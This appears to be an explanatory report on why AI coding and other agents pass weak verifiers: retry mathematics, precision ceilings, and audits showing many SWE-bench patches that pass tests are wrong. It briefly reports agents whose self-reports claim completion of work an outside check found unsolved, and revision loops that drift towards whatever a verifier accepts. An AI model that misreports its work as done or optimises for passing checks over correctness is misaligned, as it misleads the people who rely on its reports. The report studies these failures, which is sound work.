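# Verification failures in AI agents: why capable models still err when external checks are weak

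## How an AI agent works and what a verifier does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it or the software around it ends the loop. People use agents to write code, search the web, answer customers and operate other software. The verifier is whatever determines whether the finished work is good enough to accept. It may be a set of tests, a second model, a person, or just the agent's own statement that it has finished. Verification fails when the verifier accepts wrong work. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but a weak verifier can still miss the ones that remain.

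### One task from start to finish

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold is the software that surrounds the model, runs tools for it, returns the results and enforces limits. The model and the scaffold together make up the agent. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for both because, in practice, the software keeps rebuilding what was assembled beforehand while the agent runs.

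Suppose a shop's monthly report crashes for customers who placed no orders, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format, to search the code. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context. After a few rounds, the model finds that the crash comes from a function that divides a customer's total spending by the number of orders, which fails when that number is zero. The model then issues an edit that makes the function return zero in that case.

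The editing tool then returns a success message. This is the first check, and it is easy to overlook. It shows only that the tool found and replaced the old lines, not that the new lines are right.

Then the agent tests its work. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In the shop's case, the agent writes a new test that requires an average of zero for a customer without orders. It runs this test along with the project's existing ones, and they all pass. But the new test relies on the same reading of the problem as the fix, so if that reading is wrong, the test is wrong too.

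The model now writes "Fixed the crash in the monthly report" and makes no further tool call, which triggers the scaffold's stopping rule. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent repeats the cycle until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user. A rule like this checks only the form of the output and leaves the model to judge its quality. Limits on steps, time or cost can also end a run without any check of the work. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) object to this arrangement, in which one model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result suffices, and no component outside the loop can reject the output.

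The agent's output is a candidate, a complete attempt ready for checking. An outside grader, such as a server that runs the project's full test suite, may check it next. Finally, a person reads the changed lines and approves them. Benchmarks also use tests to grade candidates. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

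The fix can still be wrong. Suppose the shop's yearly summary averages these customer averages. The function should have returned "no data" for customers who bought nothing, but they now count as zeros and lower the figure. This error got through even though the tool's message was accurate, the tests passed, the loop ended normally and the reviewer saw two sensible lines. Jarmak (2026) opens *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with a similar case and notes that the record of such a run may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

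The acceptance criterion is the condition that work must meet to count as done. Here, the report must run for every customer and the shop's figures must be right. Each of the five checks tested something narrower.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A candidate is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
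|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate | True pass | False alarm |
| Wrong candidate | False pass | True rejection |

"Correct" means correct by the acceptance criterion, so changing the criterion can move a candidate from one row to the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a right answer reached through flawed steps. This is a true pass if only the answer matters, but a false pass if the reasoning must also be valid.

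False alarms often come from a mismatch between the task and the check. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assumed a particular file path. A correct script saved elsewhere would fail. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules. It found a loophole in the policy and reached what Anthropic considered a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

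The true-pass rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Both describe how the verifier treats work whose quality somebody already knows. A user is in the opposite position: the work has passed, and the user wants to know how likely it is to be right. Pass precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, answers that. It also depends on the solve rate, the probability that a single candidate is correct. With p for the solve rate, t for the true-pass rate and f for the false-pass rate:

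pass precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If a verifier with a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 20% checks 100 candidates, 50 of them correct, it passes on average 47.5 correct candidates and 10 wrong ones. Pass precision is therefore 47.5 out of 57.5, or about 83%. Accepting every candidate would give 50%, so the verifier adds about 33 percentage points. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this difference verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. If the true-pass and false-pass rates were equal, the gain would be zero however many candidates the verifier rejected.

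The same verifier looks very different when the solve rate changes:

| Correct among 100 candidates | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Pass precision | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 18 | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 10 | 83% | 17% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 2 | 98% | 2% |

This is the simplest reason to expect better models to help even when nobody improves the checks. But it assumes that the false-pass rate stays at 20% as the model improves, and it may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without access to reference answers passed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one.

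The table also shows why precision figures from different experiments are hard to compare. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper on training with noisy rewards, reports lower precision for a smaller verifier model than for a larger one. But the two verifiers judged the output of different trained models, so part of the gap may come from differences in how often those models were right.

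"False positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), it means the false-pass rate, the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, which fell from 8.27% to 2.11% on average when tests were added. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), it means the share of accepted work that is wrong, or one minus the pass precision, which was 1.85% (4 wrong patches among the 216 that passed the tests). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan also use the second meaning in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). In the first row of the table above, one meaning gives 20% and the other 65% for the same verifier and candidates.

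### Kinds of verifier

The main kinds, roughly from the strictest to the weakest:

- A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of a logic.
- An answer checker compares a final answer with a known correct one.
- A state check inspects what the agent left behind, such as a file or a database entry.
- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with what the tests expect.
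- A human reviewer reads or tries out the work, with as much care as time allows.
- A model judge is a language model that reads another model's work and gives a verdict, often against a written list of criteria.
- Self-verification is the agent's own examination of its candidate before it finishes.
- A self-report is the agent's statement that the work is done, taken at face value.

This ranking is loose, since a careful expert can catch things that no test suite covers. Anthropic's example of a booking agent shows the difference between a state check and a self-report. The agent may close by telling the customer that the flight is booked, which is only a self-report. A state check looks in the database for the reservation itself.

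Relying on an agent's self-report can let failed work through. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs by four models over 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but had solved only 44% of them according to an outside check. Accepting all of that model's submissions would have passed all of its correct work (a true-pass rate of 100%) and all of its incorrect work (a false-pass rate of 100%), so only 44% of the accepted work would have been correct (the pass precision).

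Stroebl and colleagues distinguish oracle verifiers, which produce no false passes, from imperfect ones. Of the 20 papers they classified, eight used an oracle, in each case a proof checker for mathematics. The other twelve used tests, model judges and similar checks in coding, question answering, planning and other fields. The distinction matters for retrying because further attempts can make up for correct answers that the verifier rejects, but cannot remove false passes. Even a proof checker is an oracle only for the statement it receives, which may differ from the one the user intended.

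Imperfect verifiers also err in different directions. Answer checkers mostly raise false alarms, for example by treating "0.5" as different from "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. Test suites and model judges tend towards false passes. Each group has exceptions, such as model-written tests, which often reject good code. The survey concludes that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its type.

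### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for verifiers rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Sudoku is the standard example. The solver has to search for a solution by trying a digit, following its consequences and backing out if they lead to a contradiction. The checker only has to inspect each row, column and box, 27 in all, and confirm that the printed digits are still in place.

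Computer scientists don't know whether such a gap between solving and verifying exists in general, a question they call P versus NP. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that P is the set of problems computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the set whose solutions they can verify efficiently. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who has a verifier can already produce solutions slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap lies entirely in how long the search takes.

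Verifying an answer can also be harder than producing one. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but there is no known quick way to tell whether some other large number is the product of exactly two primes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen because a producer needs only one correct answer and may choose an easy one, while a verifier must judge any answer it is given, including borderline cases.

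For language models, the evidence is mixed and varies by subject. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, then compared their judgments with those of human annotators. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker support than it seems, because a verifier that approved every step would match the share written correctly. On factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

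Factual claims can be hard for people to check too. Suppose an agent reports that none of a company's suppliers has ever had a product recall. To verify this, a reader must look for recalls at every supplier, which is the research the agent was meant to save them. Completeness is even harder to judge. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive, and that the right answer changes as the source material changes.

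For the shop's bug, running the report for a customer without orders takes seconds and shows whether the crash is gone. But to find out whether the new zero causes problems elsewhere, someone has to read all the code that uses the function.

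## Retrying until the verifier accepts

When a verifier rejects a candidate, the scaffold can prompt the model for another. If the verifier were perfect, even a model that solves a task once in a hundred attempts would eventually deliver a correct solution. But a weak verifier also accepts some wrong solutions, so more retries can't raise the chance that the accepted solution is correct beyond a certain limit.

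### The procedure and its formula

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model produces a candidate.
2. The verifier checks it.
3. If the verifier accepts the candidate, the scaffold returns it and stops.
4. If the verifier rejects it, the scaffold discards it and goes back to step 1, until it has used all N attempts.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues call retrying until the verifier accepts "rejection sampling" in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025), while Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues call it "accept-if-correct" in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025).

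The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Each one is a fresh draw with the same solve rate p, and the verifier has the same true-pass rate t and false-pass rate f every time. A single attempt can then end in three ways:

- The verifier accepts a correct candidate, with probability a = t × p.
- The verifier accepts a wrong candidate, with probability b = f × (1 − p).
- The verifier rejects the candidate, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + b.

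To return a correct candidate on attempt j, the scaffold must first see j − 1 rejections and then a correct acceptance. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(j − 1) × a. Adding up these probabilities for attempts 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the pass precision from the previous section. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate within N attempts. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged, so S_N approaches a/s and never exceeds it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this limit the precision ceiling. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that, with unlimited attempts, the procedure returns a wrong candidate with probability b/s and needs 1/s attempts on average.

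The example verifier in the previous section had a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 20%. With it, the chance of returning a correct candidate is:

| Solve rate | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited | Average attempts if unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 68% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% | 28% | 33% | 35% | 3.6 |

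In the bottom row, a perfect verifier would need ten attempts on average and would always end with a correct candidate. The weak verifier needs only 3.6, because it usually accepts a wrong candidate before a correct one. After ten attempts, the scaffold has returned a correct candidate 33% of the time, a wrong one 63% and nothing 4%. Someone who sees only the verifier's verdicts would count 96% of these tasks as done.

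The ceiling is easier to calculate with odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the odds before checking, p to 1 − p, multiplied by t/f, the ratio of the verifier's true-pass rate to its false-pass rate. Here t/f is 4.75, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4.75 to 9, or a 35% chance of being correct. Reaching 95% from the same solve rate would require a t/f of 171. If the true-pass rate is 95%, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.6%.

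Retrying fully makes up for false alarms only if the false-pass rate is zero. Otherwise, each false alarm gives a wrong candidate another chance to be accepted. Halving the true-pass rate in the bottom row would lower the ceiling from 35% to 21%.

The formula counts running out of attempts as a failure. A scaffold could instead return its last rejected candidate, a policy that *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* analyses. In the bottom row, fewer than 1% of rejected candidates are correct, so a scaffold that ran out of attempts would almost certainly return a wrong answer instead of reporting failure.

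### Choosing among the candidates

A system may generate a correct answer in one of its attempts but never return it. Many studies report only whether any attempt is correct, a measure called pass@k in this report and coverage elsewhere. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns that this measure can mislead a team deciding where to spend its budget, because its users receive only one answer.

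The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. Iyengar examined stored samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With thousands of attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 98% of the problems. The accuracy of majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, stayed near 43%. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples makes majority voting more likely to submit that answer.

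Retrying stops at the first accepted candidate. A system can also draw all N candidates at once and pick at random among those the verifier accepts. Iyengar shows that both methods have the same chance of success, because picking the first accepted candidate in a random ordering is the same as picking an accepted candidate at random. The formula for S_N therefore applies to both, but stopping early can require fewer candidates. In a simulation based on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, stopping early had about the same success rate while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

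Another option, called best-of-N, is to generate N candidates and return the one with the highest score, which requires a verifier that gives scores instead of plain verdicts. As N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates. This may be higher or lower than the average precision of all accepted candidates, which is the limit for retrying. Iyengar measured both cases using Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the top-scored answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, while accepting answers on a single judge's verdict gave 46% to 49%.

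A scaffold can also use scores to raise the ceiling. If it accepts every attempt that scores above a threshold, raising the threshold lowers both the true-pass rate and the false-pass rate. If the false-pass rate falls by a larger proportion, t/f rises and so does the ceiling, but the scaffold needs more attempts. The limit of a/s therefore holds for a fixed verifier at a fixed threshold, and extra computing can help when it allows a stricter check.

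Dorner and colleagues worked out how accurate retrying can get with unlimited computing. They plot the verifier's true-pass rate (t) against its false-pass rate (f) for every possible threshold, which gives the ROC curve. This limit depends on the slope of the curve at its strictest end, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If some threshold lets through correct candidates and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100%. If t/f levels off as the threshold rises, accuracy levels off too. Best-of-N reaches the same limit as retrying with an ever stricter threshold, but under weak assumptions it needs more computing for the same accuracy.

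They also prove that one generally can't infer the limit from early results. Gains from the first few attempts depend on the lenient end of the curve, which only weakly constrains the strict end. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, different verifiers gave similar accuracy at small budgets and then diverged as the budget grew. A team that sees steady improvement from one attempt to four therefore has little reason to expect the same from four to four hundred, unless it also measures how its verifier treats the highest-scoring wrong answers.

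### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula describes one task with one solve rate. Applying it to the average solve rate across many tasks gives answers that are too optimistic, for two reasons.

The first concerns how soon a correct candidate turns up. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had this solve rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from each problem's measured solve rate. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra attempts on the easy ones can't make up for that.

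The second concerns how far an accepted candidate can be trusted. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, with the same verifier as before. The average solve rate is 0.5, for which the table gives a ceiling of 83%. But the ceilings for the two groups are 98% and 35%, which average only 66%.

Accepted candidates are more likely to be wrong on later attempts because easy tasks leave the loop first. Among candidates accepted on the first attempt, 17% are wrong. By the second attempt, most of the easy tasks are gone, and 43% of newly accepted candidates are wrong. On the third, 60% are wrong, even though the model and verifier haven't changed. A team that measures pass precision on first attempts but allows ten attempts will overestimate the quality of the candidates it accepts.

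The verifier's rates can also differ between tasks. In the shop's report from the previous section, most attempts would probably return the same wrong zero, and the tests would accept them all. The false-pass rate for that task is close to 100%, even if the same test suite catches most broken code elsewhere. More attempts would make no difference, because the scaffold would accept the first candidate and stop.

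### Why weaker models could not catch up

Letting a cheap model try more often fails to make it match an expensive one when the verifier is imperfect, although many researchers in 2024 hoped the approach would work. Stroebl and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of this failure and tested it on code.

The experiments used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each comes with a modest number of tests, and other researchers had built extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests were used to judge whether a solution was correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. In one task, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list. Its function also rounded each of them down to a whole number, but it passed the original tests because they contained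 only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues then estimated how accurate each model would be if it had unlimited attempts and stopped at the first solution that passed the original tests. This estimate was lower for weaker models, because more of their accepted solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several would be less accurate than GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was with a single attempt.

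If a strong model's solve rate is higher than a weak model's pass precision, the weak model can't catch up by retrying. In the table above, retrying gets a model with a solve rate of 0.5 to at most 83%, so a model that solves 90% of tasks does better with one unchecked attempt.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a lower solve rate lowers pass precision. As models get stronger, the wrong share of accepted work can fall even while the false-pass rate rises, as Iyengar found on the same benchmarks. The poor tests were concentrated in 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in the analysis, where fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were correct. The link between weak models and false passes was stronger on these tasks.

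The experiment's setup favoured retrying in one respect, because people had written the tests and the analysis left out tasks where the tests rejected correct solutions. Its models are now old and the exercises are easy for current ones, so the cutoff at GPT-4o is of only historical interest. But the comparison between one model's solve rate and another's pass precision still applies to any pair of models and any fixed verifier.

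### When a wrong answer does harm

So far, returning a wrong candidate has counted the same as returning nothing, but in practice it is often worse. If the scaffold gives up, the user knows the task is still open, whereas a false pass may put a bug into software that people rely on.

Suppose a correct result brings a benefit of 1 and a false pass does harm c. Another attempt is then worth making only if a is greater than c × b, or equivalently if c is below a/b. For the three solve rates in the first table, the break-even value of c is about 43, 4.75 and 0.53. At a solve rate of 0.1, retrying does more harm than good once the harm from a false pass is a little over half the benefit of a correct result.

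If the solve rate were known and computing were free, the best number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited, because every attempt would have the same odds. But when tasks vary in difficulty, each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, so the best number is often small.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following odds for each attempt, provided that the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones:

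| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a true pass | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a false pass is more likely than a true one. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct result does good, the scaffold should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it shouldn't use the model for these tasks at all.

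Measurements by Stroebl and colleagues support this. They took 200 solutions per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and recorded the average reward for each limit on attempts, at costs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough costs, the best limit was zero. The decline was much more gradual for some model families than for others, and they found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

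The paper doesn't specify a realistic cost for any particular use, and the cost must vary widely. A wrong draft that a programmer will read anyway wastes a few minutes, while a security hole can do far more damage than the feature was worth. Incorrect solutions that passed also tended to be worse code in other ways. When the prompt asked for a certain naming style or a comment on each line, they followed those instructions less often than correct solutions did.

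### Attempts that share their mistakes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Tasks can differ in difficulty as long as the formula is applied to each one separately, but within a task, knowing the result of one attempt must not help predict the next. Iyengar notes that duplicate or nearly duplicate answers break this condition and may bias the results, especially when there are many attempts.

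Adding a second model may help only a little, because different models often fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, have a correlation of 0.80 across MATH problems. Dividing the attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added 5 if their failures were independent. Much larger groups also share failures. For example, 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified all failed on the same 26 of its 500 bug reports. Taking repeated votes from model judges has a similar problem, since the judges often make the same errors.

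Agents also usually see the error message and revise the rejected candidate rather than start over, so each attempt depends on the one before. This can help, because the message contains information that a fresh attempt would lack, but it can also steer the work towards whatever the verifier accepts. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies whether reported acceptance can rise in such loops while true validity falls. The formula can't predict this, because the solve rate and the false-pass rate may both change between revisions.

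### Planning from a small labelled pilot

If the ceiling depends on a few rates, a team can measure them before deciding how to spend its budget, as Iyengar proposes in a method called SPLIT. The team first runs a pilot, typically making 8 to 64 attempts at each of several tasks for which it knows which candidates are correct. From the results, SPLIT estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how strongly the failures of different models overlap, and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates. A plan specifies which models to use, how many attempts to make and how much to verify. SPLIT predicts the success of each possible plan within the budget, and the team adopts the one with the highest predicted success.

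Iyengar tested this on existing public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering, covering 26 models and the 175 agent systems. The planner learned from some of the tasks and chose plans for the rest. In each setting, a version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan chosen in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets allowed several attempts by a small model but not even one by the large model.

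The best amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier was a language model that estimated the probability that a patch was right. When the agent had one attempt, rejecting patches rated below 50% lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and the agent could not try again. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But this scoring counts a wrong patch as no worse than a missing one. If wrong patches do harm, filtering may be better even with a single attempt.

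Measuring the verifier also helps forecast success rates. With simulated verifiers that sometimes accepted wrong answers, a curve fitted to the pilot's success rates kept predicting growth, and its forecasts for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the success formula. With real tests on CodeContests, the formula's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. These forecasts are possible despite the proof by Dorner and colleagues because the pilot's labels show how the verifier treats wrong candidates, which the accuracy curve alone does not.

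Planning can bring the solve rate close to its ceiling but doesn't raise that ceiling. In one comparison on CodeContests, with the public example tests as the verifier, the chosen plan solved 15.3% of problems at the largest budget, while the best plan in hindsight solved 16.5%. The pilot must also resemble the work to come. When Iyengar built small pilots from the oldest agent systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones. The labels must come from a more reliable check than the verifier under study, so the method suits teams that can carefully check a sample but not everything.

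False passes can also undermine more efficient ways of dividing attempts between tasks. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), Bae considers tasks that share one pool of attempts, where a task gets no more attempts once the verifier accepts a candidate. When attempts rotated among the unsolved tasks, the small model Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of the MATH problems with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Favouring problems that a related model had previously solved raised this to 27%.

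Bae then added errors to the verifier. When it rejected 20% of correct answers, the gain from this smarter allocation survived. When it accepted 2% of wrong answers, the gain fell from 11 points to about 7, and at 5% it almost vanished. At that 5% rate, a hopeless problem has a 56% chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted in 16 attempts. Most of the hopeless problems therefore left the pool as apparent successes, and there was little left to allocate. The damage depends on the false-pass rate relative to the solve rate, and this model solved only about 1% of the problems on a single attempt.

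## Software tests as verifiers, and the wrong code they pass

For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, so the rate at which it passes wrong code limits the precision that retrying can reach. Researchers have re-examined patches (proposed code changes) that had passed a benchmark's tests. The newest audit, from October 2026, found that between 8% and 54% of them were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Other audits found many tests that reject correct code.

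### How a test suite judges code

A test suite runs code on chosen inputs, and the code normally passes only if every result matches the expected one. The suite gives no direct evidence about how the code behaves on other inputs.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The test suite has two tests, which check that the function returns "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024.

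The agent writes a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes both tests but is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. A function that returned "yes" for every even year would pass too.

Adding tests helps only if they include inputs that the code gets wrong. The agent's leap-year rule is wrong for three years in every 400. If a share q of all inputs gives a wrong result, n randomly chosen inputs reveal the error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Testing ten random years would therefore reveal the error about 7% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require testing 398. A tester who knows the calendar rules can find it by testing 1900 alone.

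A test can run the right input and still miss a fault if it doesn't check that the answer is correct. For example, a further test could run the agent's function on 1900, check only that it returns some answer, and pass. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, but this doesn't show whether the tests check the answers. The agent's function has a single line, which both tests run, so coverage is already 100%. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports test suites that had 100% coverage but detected only 4% of the faults that researchers had planted in the code.

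A test's expected result can also be wrong. A programmer who believes that 1900 was a leap year might write a test that requires "yes" for that year, which would reject the correct function and accept the agent's incorrect one.

### Wrong patches that pass

Most audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports. Its tests come from the code changes that originally fixed the bugs. Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to rule out every wrong fix an agent might produce.

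*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems. The benchmark had run only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (8%) failed. They also built PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests to find differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the developers' patch. It found differences in 260 patches (30%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

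A bug report may leave some behaviour unspecified, so a difference is not always an error. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, reports that the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, so anywhere from 29% to 95% of the sample was wrong.

Some verdicts are unreliable even when the tests are sound. Another project, UTBoost, found mistakes in the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs. Wu and colleagues report that correcting these mistakes changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

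In a much larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the systems that ranked in the top 30 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote these tests in two stages. In the first, it added tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never ran. In the second, it wrote subtly wrong versions of the developers' patch that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them.

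The stronger suites rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth. The original tests had accepted 394 of its patches and rejected 106. Of the accepted patches, 83 were wrong, which gives a pass precision of 79%. Even if all 106 rejected patches were wrong, the tests had accepted 83 of 189 wrong patches, so the false-pass rate was at least 44%.

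One task concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch first converts the password to text because the other program accepts only text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if someone set the password as a number. But the bug report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a lenient reader might not call these patches wrong.

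Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong data type, as in the Django example | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary values | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

A manual check of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues describe this as a false-alarm rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. The researchers repaired these tests before producing the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15% of those that had passed. The tasks whose new tests needed repair are therefore about a tenth of the total but account for almost a quarter of the rejections.

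The October 2026 audit, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a different method and newer models. It examined 4,487 passing runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 on five benchmarks. For each run, an auditing agent listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. A second agent then discarded tests for anything the task description didn't require. The audit refuted 1,545 of the runs, or 34.4%.

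| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Solve rate after the audit | Estimated false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (8%) | 74% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18%) | 53% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29%) | 36% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (44%) | 26% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (54%) | 16% | 23% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest refuted shares, even though their creators wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that careful test design doesn't remove the problem. The last column, calculated from their counts, supports this but also shows that the new tests are probably no worse than the old ones. If every run the benchmarks rejected was wrong, as this column assumes, all five accept about a quarter of wrong work, and the refuted share varies mainly because models solve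 fewer of the harder tasks. The figures for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon come from very few runs.

The two audits' figures for SWE-bench Verified differ, at 20% and 8%. Part of the difference must come from the models, since Yao and colleagues tested only GPT-5.6 on this benchmark, while Yu and colleagues covered 30 older systems. The methods also differ. SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the developers' patch, so it can penalise choices that the task left open. When Yao and colleagues applied it to three of the other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its 248 rejections. That audit could also be wrong, because a language model made the final judgment about what each task required.

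### What maintainers would merge

Project maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, expect more from a patch than a passing test suite. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks in three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a human or an AI had written each patch.

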